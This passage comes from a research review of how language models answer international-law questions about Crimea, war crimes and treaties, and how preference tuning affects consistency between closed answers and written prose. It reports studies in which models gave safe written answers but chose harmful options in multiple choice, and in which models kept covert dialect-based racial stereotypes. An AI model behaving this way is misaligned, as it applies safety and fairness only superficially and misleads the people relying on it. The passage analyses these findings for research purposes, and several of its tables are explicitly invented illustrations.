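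Other states' positions can change. In 2025 Donald Trump spoke about recognising Crimea as Russian. Sabanadze (2025), in *Trump’s proposal to recognize Crimea as Russian would set a dangerous precedent*, argued that recognition would encourage states with similar aims, notably China. American recognition would change the correct answer to "Does the United States recognise Crimea as Russian?" but not to questions about who governs the peninsula or what the General Assembly resolved in 2014.

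A study that scores answers about disputed territory therefore has to choose a rule for which answers count as correct. Li and colleagues used the country that English Wikipedia listed as the controller, and marked the controller as unknown for the 90 territories without exactly one. They call the measure "concurrence" instead of accuracy because the territories are disputed. But they ask the model whose territory a place is and score its answer against who controls it. Under this rule, GPT-4's two peacekeeper answers naming Ukraine would count as failures because Russia controls Crimea, even though they agreed with each other and followed the instruction to use the recognised status.

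The choice of rule matters for other territories too. The table uses descriptions from Li and colleagues and from Castillo Eslava and colleagues.

| Territory | Who governs | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Crimea | Russia | The General Assembly supports Ukraine's sovereignty |
| Golan Heights | Israel | Internationally recognised as part of Syria |
| Transnistria | The breakaway authorities, in most of the region | Internationally recognised as part of Moldova |
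| Taiwan | The Republic of China | Claimed by the People's Republic of China; the Republic of China has no UN recognition |

Two models could each be consistent and still disagree on the first three territories, if one always named whoever governs and the other always named the recognised sovereign. GPT-4 once gave both kinds of answer about Taiwan in a single reply. Asked in simplified Chinese to answer as a UN peacekeeper, it chose the People's Republic of China, then explained that the Republic of China actually controlled the island.

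The reference answers can also change while a model stays the same. Li and colleagues compared versions of the Wikipedia list from 2021 and 2023. Of the 181 territories in both, 21 had a named controller in one version and none in the other, because editors had changed the entries. A model's score on those territories would depend partly on which version a researcher used.

More precise questions avoid much of the difficulty. A researcher can check the answers to "Which state governed Crimea in October 2026?" and "Whose territorial integrity did the General Assembly affirm in its 2014 resolution on Crimea?" without deciding the dispute. If a model answers both correctly but chooses "Russia" in BorderLines, it may have interpreted "territory of" to mean control.

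### Labels used in passing

The same model can label one place differently across the encyclopedia articles it generates. In the infobox for LLMpedia's *Crimea annexation (2014)*, GPT-5 mini gave the location as "Crimea, Ukraine" and the outcome as de facto Russian control. In LLMpedia's *Russian annexation of Crimea (2014)*, it used an infobox for countries and regions, with a capital and an official language, and named the subject "Republic of Crimea (claimed)". The infoboxes differ in emphasis but don't contradict each other, because "claimed" keeps the second from endorsing Russia's position.

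The type of box probably affects the choice of words. For LLMpedia's *annexation of Crimea*, DeepSeek V3.2 used a box for a military conflict, which needs a result, and entered "Russian victory". That describes who won control, not who had the right to it. Llama 3.3 used a box for a territorial dispute in LLMpedia's *Annexation of Crimea* and listed Russia and Ukraine as claimants. A coder who looked only for the winning or first-named country would wrongly mark both entries as pro-Russian. These four entries are illustrations and don't show how often each model would use such labels.

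Models may learn short labels from equally short texts. Dobrovolsky searched for documents that mention Crimea in C4, a large collection of web text for training language models. He reports that almost 900,000 of 34.1 million such documents, or 2.6 per cent, tied it to Russian addresses or to the name "Republic of Crimea". He attributes about 5 per cent of these to Russian state media and related sites, and the other 95 per cent to everyday sources such as hotels, university registers, bank directories and weather forecasts.

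Dobrovolsky calls this contamination by propaganda, but his figures suggest that it is mostly routine addresses. A model trained on these addresses may reproduce a Russian one without having learned that Russia is the legal sovereign. Dobrovolsky also gives no matching count for Ukrainian addresses, so the 2.6 per cent figure does not show which label a model would have seen more often.

The filter behind the count also makes mistakes. Two reviewers checked 300 flagged documents and confirmed about 90 per cent of those in English, 95 per cent in Ukrainian and 97 per cent in Russian. They rejected a protest against the bridge between Russia and Crimea that called the peninsula an integral part of Ukraine. Some of the confirmed labels are wrong too. One reviewer confirmed a passage arguing that history "cannot be used to prove that Crimea is Russian", and a biography that said the pianist Vitya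 Vronsky was born in 1909 in "the Russian Crimea", which was correct at the time because the peninsula belonged to the Russian Empire.

These errors are too few to change the finding that Russian addresses are common. But the review covered only documents that the filter flagged, so it cannot show how many the filter missed.

### How Crimea becomes Russian on a generated map

Dobrovolsky reports that when he needed an interactive map of Europe, ChatGPT, Gemini and a third tool all showed Crimea in Russia's colour. He also gave the coding tools Lovable and Claude Code the prompt "make a dashboard". Both used Natural Earth's data, assigned Crimea to Russia and included its population in Russian statistics. Li and colleagues put that population at 2.4 million, about 1.6 per cent of the population they list for Russia and 5.6 per cent of the one they list for Ukraine.

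Dobrovolsky writes as an advocate. He wants artificial intelligence companies, publishers and people who maintain map data to follow international law on Ukraine's borders, and he compares Russian labels to a virus. His article doesn't give the exact wording of the map prompts, the model versions or the number of runs. It mentions an investigation of 16 models but doesn't give each model's results. The article is good evidence that such maps occur, but not of how often they do.

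The route he proposes has four steps:

1. Natural Earth's record for Crimea has "Russia" in the field SOVEREIGNT, although the next line contains the region's Ukrainian code, UA-43.
2. Mapping packages, which are pieces of ready-made code, supply country outlines from this data.
3. A model asked for a map writes code that loads one of these packages.
4. The user's browser runs the code and colours Crimea according to the data.

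This account is plausible for maps that load their borders from a file. Dobrovolsky says the four most popular packages using the data have more than 20 million downloads a week. His count of the thousands of packages that depend on D3, ECharts and Leaflet is less convincing, because a package can depend on D3 or Leaflet without showing Crimea. D3 is a general drawing library, and many programs that use it contain no map. Leaflet displays whatever map layer a programmer supplies.

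A model can answer the legal question correctly and still produce a map that shows Crimea as part of Russia, because the map's borders can come from a file the model loads. Answering the question requires the model to name a country, but making the map may require only a few lines of code that load the file and colour each country in it. The code need not mention Crimea. The model's knowledge of the law doesn't affect the border unless the model checks the file or adds code to change the border.

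A model can also write the outline itself, point by point. The border then comes from the model, so showing Crimea as Russian would reveal more about what the model had learned. Dobrovolsky discusses map data and training text as parts of the same contamination, but they affect outputs differently. Replacing a map file would immediately change every map that loads it but not the model's answers. Changing the training text would affect only models trained on the new text. Eight of the nine models that Alali and colleagues tested named Ukraine as Crimea's owner, so most recent models don't seem to have learned that it belongs to Russia.

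People also make maps from Natural Earth data. Dobrovolsky found that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, had published a map showing Ukraine without Crimea with a study of what people expect from AI. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* also uses Natural Earth boundaries for its world map. Someone who uses a standard file for a chart about public opinion may never check how it shows Crimea, and a model that does the same has not necessarily taken a side.

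### When the map still contradicts the answer

Readers may see a contradiction between a model's text and its map, wherever the border on the map came from. In an invented example, a model writes a school handout with the sentence "Crimea is internationally recognised as part of Ukraine" above an unlabelled map that shows Crimea in Russia's colour. A pupil would reasonably conclude that either the sentence or the map is wrong.

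Many interactive maps also show information when a user points at a region. If the generated code displays the SOVEREIGNT field, the user will read that Russia is sovereign over Crimea, which contradicts a model's answer that Ukraine is. Labeling the field "Governed by" would remove the contradiction without changing the data.

A controlled test could show where the disagreement comes from. A researcher would ask the same model, 100 times each and in one language, to name Crimea's legal sovereign, say who governs it, write a hotel address in Simferopol and draw a map of Europe. In an invented example, the model names Ukraine as sovereign 98 times and Russia as the governing power 99 times, ends 60 addresses with "Russia" and colours Crimea as Russian on 90 maps. The maps agree with its answer about control and appear to disagree with its answer about law. These results alone don't show whether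 the maps were meant to represent control or law.

The researcher could then request a map of internationally recognised borders. If 95 of 100 maps showed Crimea as Ukrainian, that would mean the model could apply the legal rule when the prompt stated it, and that the earlier maps had followed a default. If 70 maps still showed Crimea as Russian, those 70 would contradict the model's legal answer. To find the cause, the researcher could rerun the code with a file that assigns Crimea to Ukraine. Any map that changed would have taken its border from the file.

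## Do models apply the law as they state it?

Most legal questions take more work than naming Crimea's legal sovereign, which takes one word. They require stating a rule, deciding whether the facts of a case fall under it, and often describing the same events to readers who aren't lawyers. A model that does one of these correctly may still get another wrong.

### One case in three forms

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to conscript or enlist children under 15 into armed forces, or to have them take an active part in fighting. Suppose a model states this rule correctly. In a new conversation, a researcher describes a report by UN monitors that the army of Valdoria, a fictional country, abducted 3,500 children under 15 from schools in neighbouring Kestran and sent them into combat. The model classifies this as a war crime. In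 a third conversation, the researcher gives the same facts and asks for a short news report. The sentences in this table are invented.

| Sentence in the news report | Set beside the rule and the classification |
|---|---|
| "Valdoria's army took 3,500 children from their schools and sent them to fight." | No conflict: the sentence gives the facts without a legal label |
| "Valdoria's use of child soldiers may be a war crime." | No direct conflict: journalists often hedge before a court has ruled |
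| "Valdoria faces criticism over its recruitment drive." | No contradiction, but the sentence omits what makes the case a crime |
| "Thousands of young Kestrans have volunteered for Valdoria's army." | Contradicts the facts in the prompt |
| "Valdoria's recruitment drive was harsh but lawful." | Contradicts the classification |

The sentence about volunteers is false, but it would not change the classification, because the rule also covers children who enlist willingly. A news report can therefore get the facts wrong without implying a different view of the law.

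A model's classification can also contradict its stated rule. This happens if it gives the age limit as 15 and then classifies recruiting 16-year-olds as a war crime under the same article. Calling the recruitment cruel, or unlawful under some other treaty, would not contradict the rule.

The hedge "may be a war crime" is harmless in a single report, but it would matter if the model used it when Valdoria recruited the children and not when Kestran did.

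### Exchanging the countries

Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of unequal treatment in *Poli-Bias*. With help from postdoctoral researchers in international law, they wrote 61 scenarios about genocide, aggression, war crimes, crimes against humanity and violations of maritime law. Each scenario has one slot for the country that commits the act and another for its target. The team filled the slots with two countries, then swapped them, keeping the year, the numbers and the invented place names the same.

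Each prompt set one of four tasks:

- classify the act under the Rome Statute and humanitarian law
- rate its severity from 1 to 10 and explain the rating
- write the strongest legal defence of the country that committed it
- write the strongest legal case for the target

Half of the 32 country pairs were rivals, such as Russia and Ukraine or China and Taiwan. The other half were controls, either fictional countries or real ones without a recent conflict, such as France and Germany. Seven open-weight models each answered 800 pairs of prompts at a temperature of zero. None of the prompts asked for a news report.

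A judge model, Claude Opus 4.5, compared the two responses in each pair. It scored their differences from 0 to 3 on each of five criteria, for a total of 0 to 15: loaded wording, the apparent seriousness of the harm, the depth of the arguments, the legal standards applied, and the assignment of responsibility. The judge scored every pair twice, once in each order, and the researchers averaged the two scores.

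One scenario is close to the Valdoria case. Mistral Small 3.2 classified the recruitment of about 3,500 children, first with Armenia's army as the perpetrator and then with Azerbaijan's. Both responses began by calling it a violation of the Rome Statute's article on war crimes. Only the response about Azerbaijan added that the acts could amount to genocide if they were part of an effort to destroy a group. The pair scored 5.5. The responses don't contradict each other, because one raises a possibility that the other leaves out, but a reader would come away with a worse impression of Azerbaijan for the same conduct.

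| Model | Score, rival countries | Score, control pairs | Difference | Task with the highest score, rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2.87 | 2.23 | 0.64 | Classification |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.95 | 2.45 | 0.50 | Classification |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.78 | 2.90 | 0.88 | Defending the perpetrator |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 4.16 | 2.43 | 1.73 | Defending the target |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 4.53 | 3.75 | 0.78 | Classification |
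| MiniMax M2.7 | 4.95 | 3.63 | 1.32 | Severity |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 4.96 | 2.85 | 2.11 | Defending the target |

Every model treated rivals less evenly than controls, but the scores in the first two columns mostly reflect ordinary variation between long texts. When Abboud and colleagues changed only the wording of the prompt's opening line, a sample of the rival pairs still scored 2.54. Exchanging the countries raised that score by 1.24 points, to 3.78, compared with an increase of 0.57 for controls.

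Refusals also affect the scores. GPT-OSS 120B refused about a fifth of the requests involving rivals, usually for both countries, which counts as equal treatment. Qwen3.5 122B rejected the premise of the scenario for only one of the two countries in 22.3 per cent of the rival pairs. Excluding the pairs in which it rejected a premise lowered its score from 4.96 to 3.27. Some of these objections may be accurate. The larger Qwen model accepted that Saudi Arabia had dropped a 2,000-pound bomb, but when Yemen was the attacker, it pointed out that Yemen's forces have no such capacity. This unequal treatment comes from knowledge about the world as much as from a preference for Yemen.

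The judge agreed with the human coders less than the coders agreed with each other. On 50 pairs, weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.75 between two human coders and 0.50 between the judge and the coders. Half of these pairs were the ones on which two judge models had disagreed most. On the other half, drawn at random, the figures were 0.81 and 0.69. A model's average score is therefore more trustworthy than its score on any one pair.

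### Which tasks were least even?

The least even task, meaning the one with the highest score, varied by model. It was classification for three models and defending the target for Qwen3.5 122B, which scored 6.4 on that task. These figures cover only rival countries and include the ordinary variation between texts. A task that produces longer answers could score higher simply because they can differ in more ways.

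In the severity task, the two ratings of the same act differed by an average of only 0.37 points out of 10 for rivals and 0.22 for controls. Most ratings were at or near 10, so they had little room to differ. A researcher who recorded only these closed answers would have seen almost no unequal treatment, even if the explanations beside them used different language for the two countries.

Exchanging countries tests whether a model treats them equally, but not whether it takes the same position in different generation modes. In this invented example, one model treats countries unequally but keeps the same position across modes, while the other treats them equally but changes its position.

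| Model | Task | Valdoria recruits the children | Kestran recruits the children |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Classification | War crime | War crime |
| A | News report | Lawful recruitment | Lawful recruitment |
| B | Classification | War crime | Possible violation |
| B | News report | War crime | Possible violation |

Model A treats the two countries equally but contradicts itself between tasks. Model B answers consistently across both tasks but applies different standards to the two countries. Swapping the countries would reveal only Model B's fault, while comparing answers between tasks would reveal only Model A's.

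The Poli-Bias scores therefore can't show whether a model's legal classifications match its prose. The defence tasks would be a poor substitute for a news report because they assign the model a side. To measure any mismatch, a researcher would have to add a neutral writing task and use the same cases in every task.

### How much do legal answers vary anyway?

Such a comparison would also have to account for differences between repeated answers to the same legal question. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, measured these differences on 500 cases from United States federal appeals courts. They chose cases in which one judge had dissented, so that both sides had a serious argument. They used a model to summarise each case in five paragraphs, change the names and include the best arguments for each side. They then prompted three other models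 to reason step by step and pick the party that should win.

Each model answered every question 20 times at a temperature of zero, which should in principle have produced identical answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave both possible answers at least once on 10.6 per cent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0 per cent and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4 per cent. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme could only suggest causes because the companies' systems are closed. One is that servers may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding and can occasionally change which token scores highest. The rest of the analysis may then differ.

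A question counted as unstable even if 19 answers favoured one party and only one favoured the other, so the 50.4 per cent does not mean that Gemini would change its answer half the time if a user asked again. Two random runs would disagree about 10 per cent of the time with a 19 to 1 split, and 42 per cent of the time with a 14 to 6 split.

On some questions, Claude's answers were split almost evenly. When asked about a Colorado law that kept lawyers from using court records to find clients, Claude gave its more common answer in only 55 per cent of the runs. A single mismatch between a short answer and an essay on that case would therefore be no evidence that Claude answers differently in the two modes.

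These models date from 2024 and the cases were designed to be hard, so the rates are weak evidence of how current models handle a clear rule such as the ban on recruiting children. But in *Poli-Bias*, newer models also produced noticeably different legal analyses after a trivial change to the opening line.

### Answers that change with the user

A legal answer can also depend on what the user wrote earlier in the conversation. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) added the same questions to the end of 8,011 real conversations between chatbots and 1,396 people whose age, gender, ethnicity and other characteristics were on record. They then compared the answers across groups of users.

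The questions included 100 about legal rights, such as whether a landlord in Seattle may raise the rent without notice, and 132 factual questions on politically charged subjects, such as whether climate change is making extreme weather more frequent. The correct answers do not depend on who is asking. Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B had to reply "yes" or "no", and the researchers recorded the probability of each word. They excluded questions where the combined probability of the two words was below 95 per cent, which guards against first-token errors.

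Both models' answers shifted with the user's identity. Llama 3 was more likely to give women and non-binary people legal answers that favoured them over their landlord, employer or other opponent. Qwen3 was more likely to do so for Black users than for white users. On the political questions, both models leaned towards liberal answers when the user was a woman, non-binary or Hispanic, and towards conservative answers when the user was Black or older.

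In some of the subject areas, which also included medicine and pay, a model's answers differed between Black and white users, or between women and men, on more than half of the questions. This makes the differences look larger than they are, because a question counted if the difference was statistically significant, and with thousands of conversations, a very small change in probability can be significant without turning a "yes" into a "no". On the paper's charts, the average effects of gender and ethnicity on these answers are around 0.1 in log-odds at most, which would move a probability of 50 per cent to about 52.5. The researchers had also selected the legal questions on which each model was least certain.

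The experiment can't separate the effect of how people write from the effect of what they write about, although the paper's title attributes the differences to the way people talk. Kearney and colleagues controlled for the broad type of conversation but not its exact subject, and some users may have stated their identity outright. Whatever the cause, a researcher who compares legal answers with articles should request both after the same conversation. Otherwise, a difference between users could be mistaken for a difference between generation modes.

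### When the law supports more than one answer

A legal expert reviewed pairs of opposite answers from Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's study and found no unsound analysis. The model had simply weighed the arguments differently. *Caveat Lector* (2024), an article on language models in legal practice, similarly notes that if a question is open to several legal approaches, some or all of the differing answers may be viable.

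Lawyers call a question indeterminate if the applicable law doesn't settle it. In *When AI Should Refuse to Decide*, Nanda, Marcos and Schutz Veiga distinguish indeterminacy from a model's lack of knowledge. More training data might help a model that doesn't know a treaty, but it can't supply an answer that the treaties don't contain.

Their example concerns three treaties on biodiversity. A research group uses an Indigenous community's traditional knowledge to collect genetic material from marine life, partly in a coastal state's waters and partly in the high seas. A company later uses the data to develop a product. The treaty on the high seas clearly requires states to give notice before the collection begins, but it is unclear whether the community is entitled to a share of the benefits from the high-seas material. The Nagoya Protocol requires companies and researchers to share benefits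 from traditional knowledge, but it doesn't cover knowledge about genetic resources from the high seas. The high-seas treaty applies there, but it doesn't settle how it relates to the Protocol's rule.

Suppose a model answers "yes" to a closed question about whether the community is entitled to a share of those benefits, then writes an essay explaining that the treaties leave the point open. The essay is accurate, but the short answer hides a choice between two readings. A coding scheme for legal texts therefore needs a label for "the law is unsettled", separate from the label for evasion. Without it, a coder might record the essay as an evasion and the "yes" as the model's real position.

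One change to the facts could make the Valdoria case indeterminate. Suppose a militia recruited the children, and Valdoria armed it and helped plan its campaign but did not direct each operation. Deeks and Hollis, in *Large Language Models and International Law*, asked ChatGPT when a state is responsible for such a group. ChatGPT listed two tests from international courts, "effective control" and the looser "overall control", and described effective control as the dominant one. Valdoria would probably be responsible only under the looser test. An article that explained this would be more accurate than one that simply called Valdoria responsible.

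But a cautious answer can also be wrong. When Deeks and Hollis asked what happens if a state joins a treaty with a reservation that the treaty doesn't allow, ChatGPT acknowledged that there were competing approaches but conflated two of them. It also wrongly stated that Australia had objected to Peru's claim to a 200-nautical-mile territorial sea, then withdrew the statement when they pressed it for evidence. That reversal followed a factual error, not any uncertainty in the law.

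Nanda and colleagues want legal software to give a plain answer where the treaties agree, set out the competing obligations where they don't, and warn users when it may have missed something. The warning is needed because the best of the four models they discuss found only 53 per cent of the relevant treaty provisions across 15 questions. Someone still has to decide which questions the law leaves open. Repeating a prompt won't settle that, since a model's answers could split evenly either because the law is unclear or because the model doesn't know it.

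### Endorsing a right and endorsing a resolution

A model may also appear to contradict itself because a legal text contains more than the principle in its title. In *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) gave four models the full texts of 5,555 resolutions that the UN General Assembly adopted without unanimity between 1946 and 2025. The models had to reply "support", "abstain" or "oppose" based only on the content, without representing any country.

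All four supported a 2020 resolution on the right to food, which passed by 187 votes to 2, with the United States against. The resolution calls hunger a violation of human dignity, but it also covers trade, finance, technology transfer and the duties of states. A government or a model could therefore accept that everyone has a right to food and still oppose the resolution, or vote for it without agreeing with every clause.

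For example, DeepSeek supported a December 2024 resolution that affirmed the Palestinian people's right to self-determination, but abstained on another from that month about Palestinian and Syrian rights over land, water and energy. The second resolution also demanded that Israel stop exploiting those resources and dealt with settlements and restitution. Chupilkin suggests that specific wording can make a model less likely to support a resolution. That is plausible, but each model voted only once on each resolution, so DeepSeek's abstention could be sampling noise.

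The models' overall rates of support make single votes even harder to interpret. GPT-5 supported 97.3 per cent of the resolutions and DeepSeek 37.8 per cent. A "support" vote from GPT-5 is very weak evidence of its view of a particular text. Its high rate is not very surprising, since the Assembly had already adopted every resolution in the set by vote, and Mexico supported 92.6 per cent of them. The rate could still reflect a general tendency to agree, like the one that may have affected models' answers to political questionnaires.

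Chupilkin did not ask the models about the rights separately, so the votes can't show how often a model accepts a right but rejects a resolution about it. A researcher could measure this by asking about the right, then each clause, then the whole resolution, many times each. A model that accepted the right but rejected the clauses on trade would have a coherent reason to vote against the resolution. If it accepted every clause and still voted against the whole, it would come much closer to contradicting itself.

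## Does preference tuning reach every kind of output equally?

Suppose a model names Ukraine in almost every closed answer about Crimea's legal status, but only two-thirds of the articles it writes imply the same. Preference tuning may have caused this gap, or it may have existed before tuning. The usual training objective allows tuning to change one generation mode much more than another. Studies of safety questions and racial stereotypes have found uneven results consistent with this, but none of the studies below tested a disputed territory in two modes before and after preference tuning.

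### What the training objective rewards

In preference tuning, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a *reward model* learns from their choices to give each response a score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the standard objective for the next step, which is to maximise

expected reward − β × divergence from the starting model

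The reward r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x. The divergence measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty for this change. The penalty keeps the responses varied and close to the kind of text the reward model can score accurately.

For each prompt, the best possible probabilities are

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

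Here π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gave to the response. Tuning multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward, and Z(x) rescales the results so that the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. The proof takes three steps:

- For one prompt, the objective is the average of r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the tuned model's responses.
- Rearranging the formula for π* gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). With this substitution, the objective becomes β log Z(x) minus β times the divergence of π from π*.
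- Z(x) does not depend on the tuned model, and a divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The objective is therefore highest when π equals π*.

Every term in the formula concerns a single prompt. The full objective is an average over prompts, so a legal question and a request for an essay each have their own solution. The essay gets no extra reward for agreeing with the answer to the legal question. Rafailov and colleagues also show that adding to the reward any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves the optimum unchanged, so only reward differences between responses to the same prompt affect it.

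Their own method, direct preference optimization, trains the model on the comparisons without a separate reward model but has the same optimum. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the same formula.

The two modes can still agree after tuning if the rewards favour the same position in both. The formula multiplies the odds of "Ukraine" against "Russia" by exp(d/β), where d is the difference between their rewards. For a closed question, the country is the whole answer, so d may be large. Two essays can differ in organisation, tone, length and dozens of facts, so a rater who compares them may not notice that one gives a hotel's address as "Simferopol, Russia". If essays that imply Russian sovereignty get about the same reward as the others, tuning will hardly change how often the model writes them.

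The formula also assumes that the probabilities for each prompt can change independently, but a real model uses the same *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, for every prompt. Training on legal questions can therefore change essays too, and may well make them agree more often. But if the training prompts include no requests for essays, the objective does not measure whether the essays improve, stay the same or get worse.

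### Measuring the model before and after tuning

In this invented example, a researcher tests the same model before and after preference tuning.

| | Before | After | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed answers that name Ukraine | 70% | 95% | 25 | 2.1 |
| Articles that imply Crimea is Ukrainian | 60% | 65% | 5 | 0.2 |
| Gap between the modes | 10 points | 30 points | | |

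The *log-odds* of a share p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). For closed answers, the odds rise from 2.33 (70:30) to 19 (95:5), a factor of 8.1, so the log-odds rise by ln 8.1, or about 2.1. For articles, the odds rise from 1.5 to 1.86, so the log-odds rise by about 0.2.

Log-odds suit this comparison because the formula predicts that they change by exactly d/β for a choice between two answers. For articles, d is a kind of average over all the texts on each side. In the example, tuning favoured Ukraine about ten times as strongly in closed answers as in articles. If the articles had also shifted by 2.1, their share would have risen to 92 per cent, and the gap would have shrunk to 3 points.

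Percentage points alone can make tuning look uneven when it isn't. If the closed answers had started at 50 per cent and the articles at 5, adding 2.1 to the log-odds of both would take them to 89 and 30 per cent. The gap would grow from 45 to 59 points even though tuning affected both modes equally.

Without the earlier measurements, the researcher would know only that the finished model scores 95 and 65 per cent. At least three different histories could have produced that result (all invented):

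| History | Closed answers | Articles | Effect of tuning on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven tuning | 70% → 95% | 60% → 65% | Grew from 10 to 30 points |
| No effect | 95% → 95% | 65% → 65% | Unchanged at 30 points |
| Nearly even tuning | 90% → 95% | 45% → 65% | Shrank from 45 to 30 points |

Testing only the closed answers before and after tuning isn't enough either, because the articles might have changed just as much. The researcher needs to test both the closed answers and the articles, each before and after tuning.

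The choice of the earlier model also matters. The starting model in the formula has usually already been trained on example responses, so comparing a base model with a finished assistant measures the combined effect of that training and preference tuning. Base models also tend not to answer questions unless the prompt contains worked examples, so the prompts for the two models may differ.

### Values in short and long answers

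In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) compared short and long answers from five small models, each in a base and a tuned version. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and came from the Llama 3, Gemma 2, Mistral, Qwen 2 and OLMo families. Three of the tuned versions were trained with direct preference optimization. Gemma's developers used a reward model and then merged several models, while Mistral's developers tuned it only on example responses.

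The short answers came from DailyDilemmas, a set of 1,360 everyday moral dilemmas. One asks whether a woman should disclose her health status. Disclosing it is linked to values such as honesty and courage, while staying silent is linked to privacy and independence. The model had to reply with only its chosen action. Nair and Wang estimated how strongly it favoured each of 301 values, using an algorithm designed to rate individual players from the results of team games. Values often linked to the chosen action got high ratings.

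For the long answers, the models had to write 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those that reflected the values they preferred. GPT-4o identified the values in each argument, and a value scored higher if it tended to appear earlier. Nair and Wang then correlated these scores with the ratings from the short answers.

The correlations were weak but generally higher after tuning. Tuning also made long answers to the dilemmas more consistent with each other when the number of arguments changed. It did not reliably help on 63 questions from OpinionQA, a survey dataset about public issues such as crime, health and automation. Long answers of different lengths agreed less on those questions than on the dilemmas. The OpinionQA comparison involved only long answers, so it doesn't show whether tuning brought short and long answers on public issues closer together.

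Less random variation could explain some of the improvement. Nair and Wang also sampled ten long answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.9 and found that the order of values was more stable in the tuned models. Noise in either the short-answer or the long-answer scores lowers the correlation between them. In a made-up example, the true correlation is 0.5 and the short-answer scores contain no noise. If stable differences account for 40 per cent of the variation in the long-answer scores, the measured correlation will be 0.5 × √0.4, or 0.32. If tuning raises that share to 90 per cent, the measured correlation will rise to 0.47, although the true correlation has not changed.

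Tuned models may also be better at following the instruction to put their preferred values first. If a base model didn't follow it, its ranking would have little connection to its choices. The study is therefore evidence that tuning made the measured preferences somewhat more consistent, but weaker evidence that it brought the model's positions in the two modes closer together.

It's hard to tell whether preference tuning improves consistency more than tuning on example responses alone, because the tuned Mistral was the only model trained the second way. It was among the least consistent models, but OLMo was also inconsistent, and its developers had used direct preference optimization.

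### Safe answers and safe choices

An older experiment found that models wrote safe answers much more reliably than they chose them. *Fake Alignment* (Wang, Teng and colleagues, 2023) tested 14 chat models on questions such as how to pass a drug test while still using drugs. The models first answered in their own words, and GPT-4 judged whether each answer was safe. The models then chose between a safe reply and a harmful one.

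The researchers also tested the models on 100 school science questions in both forms, to check whether they could handle multiple choice at all. The table shows the results for six of the models, with multiple choice first and written answers second.

| Model | Science questions | Safety questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 90% / 95% | 96.0% / 100% |
| Claude | 89% / 96% | 85.3% / 98.7% |
| Qwen 14B | 86% / 88% | 69.3% / 98.7% |
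| Baichuan 2 13B | 66% / 84% | 45.3% / 100% |
| ChatGLM2 6B | 71% / 66% | 17.3% / 85.3% |
| MOSS | 52% / 58% | 10.7% / 94.7% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that safety training covered too few kinds of prompt, so the models learned the form of a safe answer but not how to recognise one. That explanation is reasonable, and the results on the science questions show that the models could answer at least some multiple-choice questions. However, the scoring probably exaggerated the difference. A model passed a safety question only if it chose the safe reply in both orders of the two options. Random guessing would pass 25 per cent of the questions, and always picking the first option would pass none. The study describes this rule only for the safety questions. Some of the lowest scores may therefore come from a preference for one position rather than for harmful replies.

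GPT-3.5 Turbo may also have had an advantage because the researchers used models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo to write the safe options, so it could have been recognising its own style.

The researchers then trained ChatGLM2 and MOSS to give the safe replies to the open questions, and retested them in both modes. Both models now answered every open question safely. In multiple choice, ChatGLM2's score rose from 17.3 to 29.3 per cent and MOSS's fell from 10.7 to 6.7 per cent. Wang and colleagues call these changes almost negligible.

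Training perfected MOSS's written answers but clearly failed to improve its multiple-choice answers. The result for ChatGLM2 is less clear, because its written and multiple-choice answers improved by similar amounts, 14.7 and 12 points. But the written answers had reached the maximum score while the multiple-choice answers remained poor, so the change in points understates how much the training affected the written answers. Judging from the percentages, there were only 75 safety questions, so the multiple-choice results changed by nine questions for ChatGLM2 and three for MOSS.

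This was training on example responses, not preference tuning, and the models are now several generations old. But it shows that a change in one mode may not carry over to another, even when both use the same weights. It also shows that free text isn't always the mode that changes least, since multiple-choice answers may change least when the training examples are written replies.

### What models say about groups and what they associate with them

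The clearest comparison of models before and after human feedback concerns racial stereotypes. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, compared GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without human feedback, with its successor GPT-3.5. They measured *overt* stereotypes by asking the models explicitly about African Americans. To measure *covert* stereotypes, they showed the models posts in African American English or standardised American English, without mentioning race, and measured which adjectives the models associated with the writer. Some posts came in pairs with the same meaning, such as "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up".

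Hofmann and colleagues scored the five strongest adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| Stereotypes | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt | 0.22 | 1.05 | +0.83 |
| Covert | −1.15 | −1.03 | +0.12 |
| Difference | 1.37 | 2.08 | +0.71 |

The overt change was statistically significant and the covert one was not. That alone doesn't prove that the two changes differed, because a small sample can miss a real effect. The measured difference between them was 0.71, or about 2.6 standard errors by a rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations. A difference that large would be fairly unlikely if both kinds of stereotype had changed equally. The calculation assumes that the nine prompts behind each average are independent.

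Hofmann and colleagues suggest that the covert stereotypes survived because the usual feedback datasets contain no examples that teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. The formula would predict this if raters penalised insulting statements about a group but never compared judgements of writers who used different dialects. However, OpenAI may have changed other parts of the training between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so human feedback may not explain the whole difference.

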